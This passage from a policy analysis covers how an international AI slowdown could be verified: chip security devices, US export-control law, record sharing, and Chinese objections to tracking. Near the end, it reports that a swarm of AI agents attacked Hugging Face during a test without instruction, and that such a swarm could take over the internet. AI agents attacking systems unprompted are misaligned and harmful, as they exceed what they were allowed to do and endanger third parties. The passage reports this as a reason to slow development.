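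Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a state cheating in secret. In 2025, they knew of no significant progress since the estimate was published in January 2024. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the Scher and Thiergart report still describes secure chips as a target for research.

### Devices that enforce the rules

Inspectors can use a log to detect a violation after it has started, but a secure device could prevent one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip from inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. In some designs, trying to open the enclosure would destroy the chip. The design would be public so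 that both sides could examine it.

Manufacturers could build the processor into new chips, or engineers could add it to existing ones. A later part of the same project, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), also considers changing only the software. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version for existing chips in less than two years.

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes two simpler rules. One is "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a valid license. The other is a "fixed set", in which a chip connects only to certain other chips and so can't join a large cluster. Neither rule shows what a chip is being used for, but a fixed set of 16 chips would directly enforce the MIRI draft's cluster limit.

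These devices could also appeal to exporters. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that the devices would let the United States sell chips widely while keeping detailed guarantees about how the chips are used. It recommends a publicly funded research program, and a halt coalition could use the results.

However, a device that can stop forbidden training might also stop permitted work. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no government could shut down another's chips on its own. This would offer little protection if one country secretly controlled the device, and each country would have reason to distrust hardware that another had made.

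### When running a model becomes dangerous

Most of these methods try to distinguish training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may become less useful as models get more of their ability from extra computation during inference and as the two workloads look more alike. Even a perfect training detector would then miss the danger that comes from inference.

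Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. For the latter, inspectors would have to examine what the model was working on, which would expose users' conversations and companies' plans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that such research may need relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. The registry has to be more complete the more capable models are when a halt begins.

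### What a location system already provides

A government that could check where its exported chips were would already have some of the equipment for checking their use.

| Part | In a location system? | What use verification would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Identity for each chip | Yes | The same identity for chips that were never exported |
| Secret signing key | Yes, on recent chips | Stronger protection against the owner |
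| Reporting channel | Yes | Capacity for logs as well as short replies |
| List of chips and addresses | Only with a registry | All relevant clusters, including domestic ones |
| Measurements of the work | No | Secure logs, power sensors or network taps |
| Declarations of the work | No | Records of training runs and models in use |
| Trusted cluster for re-running work | No | A site that both sides can guard |
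| Means of stopping forbidden work | No | Link limits, secure devices or a supervised shutdown |

Signed logs overlap most with the location technology, but they are among the methods furthest from being ready. On-site inspectors, power meters and link limits could come sooner, but they use little of that technology beyond the list of chips and addresses. They depend more on a legal right to enter the building.

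Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software comes closer to verifying what a chip is used for than a location check does, because it collects data similar to the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. Whether such data is reliable depends on who is cheating. A customer who rents chips normally can't alter what the host machine reports, so a cloud provider could look for hidden training with the hardware it has today. An operator who controls the whole machine could falsify the readings unless the chip prevented it. BIS could therefore learn something about Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia well before a halt coalition could rely on the same readings from data centers that the Chinese or American government controls.

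## What law and institutions would have to change for records to be shared?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS collect extensive information about exported chips but requires it to keep most of that information from the public. The Act gives nobody the power to limit AI training inside the United States. A halt coalition that wanted to use the American records would therefore need new U.S. laws as well as an agreement with other governments.

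### What the 2018 act lets BIS demand

The act is one of several American export laws that *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists for Congress. It covers "dual-use" goods, such as AI chips, which have both civilian and military uses.

It applies to three kinds of transaction, which the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) defines. An *export* takes an item out of the United States, and a *reexport* takes it from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is "a change in the end-use or end user" within one foreign country, so it can happen without anyone moving the chip.

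The Commerce Secretary can require licenses for all three, attach conditions, monitor shipments, and obtain from Americans and foreigners any information needed to carry out the act. The secretary must also require identification of controlled items where feasible. BIS could reasonably rely on that clause to add serial numbers to its monthly reports without new legislation.

The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section also lets BIS inspect companies' records, summon witnesses, seize goods and check on items after delivery, and a federal court can punish anyone who defies a summons. These powers are weaker abroad, where investigations must be "consistent with applicable law". An officer needs Malaysia's consent to enter a data center in Johor and, in practice, the owner's. BIS's main threat against a foreign owner is to cut off the owner's chip supply.

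Companies have few ways to challenge new reporting duties in court. The act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal rules. Companies could still argue that BIS had gone beyond its powers altogether, or fight a penalty after BIS imposed one.

A halt could run into legal trouble because BIS may use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the act's policy statement. These include carrying out international agreements, which would help a halt coalition that wanted the United States to stop chip sales to countries outside the agreement. But they also include preserving American military superiority and keeping the country's lead in science and technology. A chipmaker could argue that export controls serving an agreement to give up the lead in AI do not further all of these objectives. A court might well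 leave that judgment to the president, but Congress would be wise to settle it in advance.

### Does the act cover rented computing?

The dispute over rented chips goes back to a letter that a company sent BIS in October 2008, when cloud computing was new. BIS (2009) replied with advice that long kept rentals outside export rules. It also said that a provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality and would need a license only in special cases, such as when it knew that its service would directly help someone make chemical weapons.

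A later BIS opinion considered software that customers use online without downloading. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the agency has long held that no export takes place in such cases if the user receives no code, license key or controlled technology. As recently as January 2026, Crowell & Moring reported that BIS did not consider cloud services exports.

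Ten months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called its remote-access rule "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS wrote the rule as a restriction on chips, and even a data center's later decision to rent them to Chinese companies counts as an in-country transfer. On this reading, BIS is still regulating an item, and renting it to a Chinese company is a restricted use.

The 2009 opinion gives BIS a helpful precedent, because it shows that the agency was already attaching remote-access conditions to hardware exports 17 years before the new rule. A license exception then allowed some computers to go abroad as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, either in person or over a network. BIS advised that this condition still applied when the owner used the computer to provide an unregulated service, but it exempted cloud systems in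 which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.

The opposing argument is that the act defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology", and an hour of computing is none of these. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority to cover a service that foreign companies provide. The firm also points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* similarly says that BIS does not interpret its authorities to cover cloud services. This weakens BIS's case but does not settle the question, since an agency may ask for a clearer law without conceding that it lacks the power.

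Much depends on whether the end user of a rented chip is the customer or the data center. If it is the customer, a new Chinese customer changes the end user, and the act's definition fits well. If it is the data center, BIS has to argue that serving a Chinese company is a different end use from serving a Malaysian one, even when both are training language models.

BIS's legal authority is strongest over new shipments, because it has always been able to refuse a license based on what the buyer plans to do. Its authority is weakest over data centers that were already renting to Chinese companies when the rule took effect, since no chip is being shipped to them and neither the user nor the use has changed. The rule requires these data centers to get a license within 90 days, but WilmerHale notes that it doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift. BIS's reading of its 2023 rule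 would supply a prohibition for some of them, those where a Chinese company uses more than half of the data center. The National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule never expressly stated that supplying chips "for" a Chinese company included renting them to one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would settle most of this by adding remote access to the transactions that BIS can control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item that is under American jurisdiction and in a different location from the user. The definition seems broad enough to cover a company in Shanghai that rents H100s in Virginia, which the November rule does not cover. The government could restrict such use only after determining that it might seriously endanger American security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote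 Access Security Act* (2026).

Senators introduced their version in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee (U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS could still change its own rule, since it is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

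This argument matters to a halt coalition because, if a court rejected the remote-access rule, BIS would keep its records of exported chips but might lose its main legal basis for demanding information about the people renting them. A later administration could also return to the 2009 position. Even the bill covers only foreign users, so an American company could rent the same H100s in Virginia without BIS knowing.

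### Who may see BIS's records?

The act's confidentiality rule covers anything a company gives BIS in a license application, a required report or an investigation. BIS must withhold this information from the public, even when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest.

Suppose an American cloud company's supplier reports a delivery of 4,000 B200 chips to Johor. BIS must share the report with other agencies that enforce export controls if it is relevant to their work, and may share it with other federal agencies case by case. The chairman or senior minority member of the congressional committee responsible can ask for it. The committee may not disclose confidential details unless the full committee decides that keeping them secret would be against the national interest. Journalists and rival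 chipmakers could not get the report.

The act provides no regular way to send the report to an international body. It forbids *public* disclosure, so a confidential transfer to another government isn't clearly illegal, and the secretary could use the national-interest exception. That might be enough for a single exchange, such as giving Malaysia a list of chips that BIS thinks are missing.

It would be a poor basis for the regular updates that the MIRI draft would pass on to Beijing. A new Commerce Secretary could stop the updates by declining to find them in the national interest. Companies would probably object that the government was giving their business secrets to China. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such secrets without legal authorization, so officials would want explicit permission from Congress before sending anything.

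The act also classes international organizations and foreign governments as "foreign persons". If BIS explained to an international body how a chip protects its secret key, the explanation could count as an export of technology and require a license. The chip's address probably would not count as technology, but inspectors judging whether a location check was reliable would need both the address and the explanation.

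The U.S. law on the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps companies' information confidential but allows disclosure to the convention's international staff, the Technical Secretariat in The Hague (U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*). It also allows disclosure to Congress, for enforcement and in the national interest. A law on chip records could likewise name the body that receives the records and list what it may see.

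### What would need a new law?

The table sets out how far the 2018 act could support a shared system.

| Step | Does the 2018 act support it? | What would probably be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Record serial numbers of exported chips | Yes | A new BIS rule |
| Make foreign owners report where their chips are | Yes, at least as a license condition | A new BIS rule |
| Identify foreign companies renting chips abroad | Disputed | The Remote Access Security Act or a similar law |
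| Record chips that stay in the United States | Only where export enforcement requires it | A new law for a full inventory |
| Limit training in the United States | No | A new law, with an agency to enforce it |
| Send records regularly to an international body | Not reliably | A new exception to the confidentiality rules |
| Admit foreign inspectors to American data centers | No | An agreement and a law to carry it out |

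A company in Texas that trains a model on chips it bought in Texas exports nothing. The act does control some activities of Americans wherever they are, but only those connected with a short list of dangers, including missiles, nuclear explosives, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence services. Congress could add large training runs to that list, but this would extend an export law well beyond exports. A separate licensing law would be clearer. President Biden's 2023 order also had to rely on a different law for its domestic reports on training, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from industry.

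It is less clear whether BIS could require an inventory of chips in the United States. Smugglers can buy chips from an American dealer and ship them abroad, so BIS could argue that it needs dealers' sales records to enforce export controls. It would find it much harder to justify demanding a list of all the TPUs that Google designs for itself and keeps in Iowa.

Admitting foreign inspectors would require a separate law. The 2018 act gives its inspection powers to the Commerce Secretary and contains no provision for sharing them with Chinese officials. The Constitution also protects businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in.

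The Chemical Weapons Convention is a model here too. Congress gave international inspectors access to private American chemical plants and provided for warrants when owners refuse. BIS, which also licenses chips, helps companies prepare for these visits and sends staff to escort the inspectors, so some of its people already know how to host an international inspection while protecting a company's secrets. But visits to chemical plants last a few days, whereas the MIRI draft would keep inspectors at large data centers continuously.

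The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives an idea of how long these changes could take. The Senate approved it in April 1997, Congress passed the law to carry it out in October 1998, and inspections of private American plants began in 2000. The process took about three years even though American chemical companies had helped negotiate the treaty and publicly supported it.

### From detecting Soviet tests to a shared network

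American seismology is the most encouraging example of a Cold War monitoring system that rivals later shared. In 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and outlined a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests. American researchers soon concluded that the network would miss more underground explosions than the Geneva scientists had assumed. From 1959, the Pentagon funded Vela Uniform, a large research program on how to tell explosions from earthquakes.

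The program equipped about 120 standardized stations in some 60 countries during the 1960s. The Soviet Union did not take part. Many of the stations belonged to universities, and scientists around the world could order copies of the recordings. The Pentagon also helped Norway build a large array of seismometers, which opened in 1971 and was well placed to record Soviet tests.

In 1976, Soviet and Western seismologists began working on a shared system in an expert group attached to the disarmament talks in Geneva. The group worked on how to exchange and combine seismic recordings, and its members did not have to agree on whether to ban nuclear tests. It ran large trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, which used a prototype data center in Virginia funded by the Pentagon.

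When the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, its designers could build on all this. The Norwegian array became part of the treaty's network, and the data center in Vienna adopted software and procedures from the one in Virginia. Ola Dahlman, the Swedish seismologist who had chaired the expert group, later chaired the treaty organization's working group on verification.

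But much of the network was new. The treaty calls for 337 facilities, and only about half are seismic stations. The others detect sound waves in the air and sea or collect and analyze radioactive particles. The organization had to build most of these, connect all the facilities to Vienna and give every member access to the data. It had certified most of the facilities within about 20 years.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and the treaty still isn't in force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires haven't ratified it. Its monitoring stations operate anyway, and they detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect. Countries can therefore start using a shared record long before anyone has the right to inspect what it shows.

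The seismic case is only partly an example of repurposing. Vela's sponsors wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing, but they also needed to know whether a test ban could be verified, because one was already under negotiation when they started. The United States also kept its separate military detection system, which it still operates. A chip registry that Congress created solely to stop smuggling would start further from an international purpose than the seismic network did.

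### What survived the end of CoCom?

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is closer to today's chip controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949, without a treaty, to keep strategic goods from the Communist bloc. Its members, 17 by the end, kept common lists of restricted goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union needed every other member's consent.

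CoCom's members closed it on March 31, 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. They kept using its lists at home while they negotiated a successor. In December 1995 they agreed with Russia and other countries on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996.

Wassenaar mainly kept CoCom's lists. Its list of dual-use goods grew out of CoCom's industrial list, and American regulations still use much the same categories for electronics and computers. National licensing offices also stayed in place, so companies applied to the same officials as before. The members had to create a new secretariat in Vienna and a system for telling one another about arms sales and refused licenses.

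The veto did not carry over to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Each member decides for itself what to sell and can approve a sale that another member has refused. The arrangement also isn't aimed at any particular country, which would have been difficult with Russia as a founding member. Russia had to make concessions to join, including a promise to the United States to wind down its arms sales to Iran.

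The change took only about two years, but it produced a much weaker body. Russia gained a say over the lists, because members change them by consensus, and China has never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, agreeing on new controls became harder, and the United States and its partners began to coordinate some of them outside the arrangement.

The CoCom case suggests that an embargo's technical definitions can outlast the embargo, but it is no evidence that the enforcement powers can survive once the embargo's target joins. The MIRI draft would require much more than Wassenaar did, because China would join and the controls on outsiders would remain strict.

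### Could chip records make the same change?

In both cases, the parts that carried over most easily, such as the method for locating an explosion and the list of restricted machine tools, didn't reveal who had bought what. For AI chips, the equivalents are the definition of TPP, the format of a registry entry and the procedure for timing a chip's reply. An international body could adopt these now. But completed records show which company has which chips and where, and American companies submitted theirs under a promise of confidentiality.

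BIS could make later sharing easier by storing each chip's model, serial number and address separately from its price and the names of customers. It could also write into new licenses that the government may one day share the first set with an international body. This wouldn't oblige any future commerce secretary to share the records, but it would make it harder for companies to claim that they hadn't expected it.

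The Geneva expert group is the part of the seismic example most worth copying. American and Chinese engineers could agree on how to convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, exchange mock records of invented data centers, and look for errors. Neither government would have to promise a halt or share confidential license data. The engineers would still have to be careful about what they explained, because technical details of American chips can count as controlled technology.

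An underground explosion, though, sends waves across borders, so a station in Norway could record a Soviet test without Moscow's consent. The United States could therefore develop seismic monitoring for 17 years before the Soviet experts joined in. A training run in Inner Mongolia sends no such signal abroad, so to learn about it, outsiders need satellites, spies, data from the chips themselves, or the cooperation of the company or the host government. A chip registry without China's participation would be missing Chinese-made chips from the start.

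The other difference is that the MIRI draft allows much less time. Seismic monitoring took 37 years to get from the first Vela research to a treaty, and the chemical weapons law took 18 months from the Senate's approval of the convention. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to register their clusters. To meet that deadline, Congress would have to pass the inspection and disclosure laws before the agreement took effect, and BIS would have to start recording serial numbers years earlier.

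## Would China accept a system that began as American export enforcement?

Beijing has objected to American chip tracking since the summer of 2025, though no American law yet requires it. Chinese officials fear that the United States could use tracking features to spy on chips in China or shut them down. They also object to American rules on trade between China and other countries. Engineers could reduce the fear of hidden controls, but even a perfectly safe chip would not settle the dispute over who makes the rules.

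### The H20 summons

On July 21, 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden features that let a manufacturer control a device or collect data from it. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for the most sensitive work. The AI Action Plan, which supports location checks, came out the same week.

Ten days after the warning, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator didn't name the experts or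 describe any backdoor it had found in the H20.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called for "convincing security proofs", according to Notebookcheck's *China linked social media account escalates criticism of Nvidia H20 AI chips*. Nvidia could hardly provide them alone, because it can explain every feature it knows about but can't easily show that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing else.

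NVIDIA repeated its denial in an August post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and pointed out that its processors also run medical scanners and air traffic radar. The post also opposed American proposals for kill switches, so it was useful to NVIDIA in both Beijing and Washington.

In China, a summons carries no penalty but may lead to a formal security review. In 2023, the American memory maker Micron failed such a review within two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products. No formal review of the H20 was publicly announced. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster called the chip "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe" and reminded customers that they could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

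That September, the regulator was blunter about another Nvidia chip, telling Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands.

### Objections to American jurisdiction

In 2026, Chinese officials complained more about trade than about backdoors. In July, as senators prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the annual defense bill, the Chinese embassy accused the United States of "politicising" and "weaponising" trade and technology. Its spokesman said that disrupting supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

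BIS released its remote-access rule on November 16. The next day, China's Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", a term Chinese officials use for American law applied abroad (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

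The complaint about jurisdiction has a real basis in the rule. A Malaysian data center now needs the US government's permission to rent a large number of chips to a Chinese company, even if both companies and the Malaysian government approve of the deal.

Chinese law could also stop a willing company from taking part. In May 2025, the Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who helped carry out American restrictions on Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking Chinese law (Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*). China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. If BIS asked Tencent where its licensed chips were, Tencent would probably need Beijing's approval to answer.

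### Who could falsify a location check?

The fear of hidden controls is technically reasonable, even if the H20 has none. In a delay check, a chip signs its reply with a secret key. If Nvidia kept copies of the keys, anyone who obtained them could sign in place of the chips. If China had declared that certain chips were in Guizhou, American officials with the keys could have a machine in Vietnam reply as those chips, then accuse China of moving them abroad.

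Firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, creates a similar problem. A secure chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This stops a smuggler from installing a version that gives false reports, but it also makes an honest Chinese owner dependent on the manufacturer's version, which the owner can't replace and may not be able to read. A later update could change what the chip reports or stop it from working.

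The operator of a landmark server, which times the chips' replies, can distort the results without any key. Recording a reply 20 milliseconds late would add 2,000 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. The operator could also claim that a chip never replied, and the owner would have trouble proving that it did.

Chinese commentators have suggested other ways to hide a control in a chip. The columnist Wang Xinxi argued that the encrypted areas in Nvidia's chips could conceal a backdoor. Zhou Hongyi, chair of the security company Qihoo 360, reportedly said that someone could insert malicious code during manufacturing (Asia Times). These possibilities are reasons to inspect a chip, but they aren't evidence that Nvidia has done either.

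American officials would have the same worries about Chinese chips. A halt coalition would have to monitor Huawei's data center at Horinger, where Huawei would presumably control the keys and the firmware. Washington would be unlikely to trust data from a Huawei server showing that all the chips there were idle.

### Equipment that both countries could check

One remedy is to publish the monitoring device's design, which is part of the proposal for a separate guarantee processor. Chinese engineers could then check the design for a shutdown function, and American engineers could look for a way to fake reports. Publication is more realistic for a small device than for a whole AI chip, whose design Nvidia would want to keep secret. A simple device could also be made with older manufacturing methods that both countries have mastered.

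A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so each side would also need to take some finished devices apart. If one country had secretly altered 5% of them, the other would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered device in a random sample of 60 (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), though its engineers would still have to recognize the change. Sampling protects better against a kill switch than against spying, because a kill switch would have to be in many devices to do serious damage, while a single device in the right building might be enough for spying.

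Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict. The host fears that an instrument will collect secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host will rig it. One solution is for the inspectors to bring several identical instruments and let the host choose at random which to install and which to dismantle. Seals and cameras then protect the installed ones.

The two governments could also avoid sharing devices. Each could run its own landmark servers, and they would accept a location only when both sets of measurements agreed. At a data center, each side could fit its own power meter and compare the readings. If the readings differed, inspectors would know that something was wrong, but not necessarily who had caused it. If the governments did share a monitoring unit, it could hold a key from each country, so that neither could produce a valid report alone.

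Even a message that both sides can read may contain a secret. In the early 1980s, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories who worked on treaty verification, showed that a sender can hide a short message inside a digital signature that still looks normal and passes every check. Chinese engineers would therefore want to examine how a device produced its signatures as well as what it transmitted.

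Some researchers from the two countries are already working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes research on verification that both sides could trust, using approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and cautions that some are much more mature than others. A joint design would come closer to meeting Beijing's security concerns than anything Nvidia could publish alone, but it would take years, and neither government has committed to one.

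### Would tracking push China toward its own chips?

If Chinese companies expect American chips to report on them, they have a reason to buy from Huawei instead. Huawei's chips would not appear in American export records. A tracking system aimed at China could therefore reduce the share of Chinese computing power that it covers.

The security ministry's advice to use domestic chips supports this argument, as does the fact that the regulator named American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia. Investors also expected the November rule to help Chinese chipmakers. Shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, rose as much as 9% the next day, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). But shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, which suggests investors doubted that Chinese chips could quickly replace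 the rented ones.

It is harder to show that tracking itself causes the shift. The government made Alibaba and other companies cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D. Wang thought that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, but that Chinese companies still bought the H20 for its faster memory and Nvidia's software. Geopolitechs reported that Chinese skepticism about the H20 had also risen sharply after American officials said that selling it would slow Huawei's growth. Beijing therefore had industrial reasons to discourage purchases, whatever it believed about backdoors.

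The November rule mostly denies chips to Chinese companies, which pushes them toward Huawei whether or not anyone tracks the chips. The denial probably accounts for much more of the switch to Huawei than tracking does. Huawei's limited output slows that switch.

The loss of information could still be large. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented chips abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled ones. The rented chips are the easiest part of that supply for BIS and friendly governments to record. If Chinese developers lost access to all of them and replaced only some with Huawei chips, they would have less computing power, but more of it would be in buildings that only Beijing could inspect.

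American officials who want to slow China might consider that a good exchange. A halt coalition, which needs to find hidden clusters, would not.

### Can the United States verify a Chinese promise?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that China had already rejected a slowdown and that the United States could not check whether China kept any promise about AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

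Sacks is right that no working system exists, and his objection is a strong argument against signing an agreement today. It is a much weaker argument against developing the tools. His claim is also too broad, because satellites can already estimate the size of a site like Horinger, and inspectors could learn much more if China let them in. Lack of trust is a weak reason to give up on verification. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their agreement because the parties don't trust each other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) similarly argues that better tools would let both countries slow down without relying on good faith.

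Some Chinese commentators doubt American promises too. An account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules applied equally to its own AI companies. That condition is not an official negotiating position, but a system that recorded only exported chips would plainly not meet it.

### The US-China dialogue of 2026

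Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In its statement, the United States called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange by November. The agreement has no verification or enforcement mechanism (War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Before the summit, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the proposed AI discussions did not include chip export controls (Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

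The agreement resembles proposals that American and Chinese experts published shortly beforehand. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for human control over certain cyberattacks, limits on AI around nuclear command systems, and a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Governments could adopt these measures without counting chips.

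The incident channel might still give the two governments some practice exchanging sensitive information. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A shared chip registry would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

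The remote-access rule came three days before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI in general (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*), while Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Officials were expected to hold the first session of the AI dialogue that week, but it is unclear whether they did.

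### Would the United States admit Chinese inspectors?

The United States might also refuse. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would work at American data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their services in China, would have to give Chinese officials access to information they now keep from Chinese customers. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

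The United States was cautious even about the chemical inspections it had helped design. The law that opened American plants to international inspectors lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Senate also insisted that samples taken in the United States not be sent to laboratories abroad. If Congress attached a similar exception to an AI agreement, China would want one too, and both governments could then keep inspectors out of the data centers that worried the other side most.

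### Two records instead of one

China would almost certainly refuse to join a system that BIS ran, but a halt coalition would not need to ask it to. Each country could keep its own chip registry, using equipment it trusted, and declare the contents to a common body. American officials could then compare China's declaration with their own export records. If BIS knew of 50,000 chips that had probably reached China and the declaration listed 20,000 of them, inspectors could ask about the other 30,000.

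For this to work, China would have to declare serial numbers, including those of smuggled chips. An amnesty for their owners might not be enough, because BIS could also use the numbers to trace the exporters and dealers who supplied the chips.

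## Could export controls be traded for a mutual slowdown?

The United States could also offer to ease its export controls if China slowed its AI development along with American companies, or threaten to tighten them if China refused. Neither government would have to open its chip registry to the other, but they would still need some way to check that both had slowed down.

### Goldstein and Salib's threat

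Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue for such a threat. They want a deal on "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced AI. A reconstruction of their argument has four steps:

1. American companies are ahead, so if both countries slowed down equally, China would stay behind.
2. China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place.
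3. China will compare any deal with what it can expect without one. If it can keep racing on tolerable terms, it has little reason to accept limits.
4. The United States should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling", so that refusing looks worse to China than a deal that binds both sides.

AI chips are the obvious target for restrictions because Chinese developers have few substitutes. After BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 13% in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Alibaba, which had rented computing power from Megaspeed, led the fall.

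But a threat makes refusing the deal worse without making the deal any better. If Chinese leaders won't accept permanent second place, more pressure may convince them that this is what Washington has planned for them. The threat therefore needs to come with an offer, and the most obvious one is relief from the controls. Chinese suspicion of such deals has historical roots. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

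### What Amodei asks for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants a slowdown, but he would keep the controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second is that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

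He proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
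- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Companies would keep training models under this plan, so it is not a halt. A sequel, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

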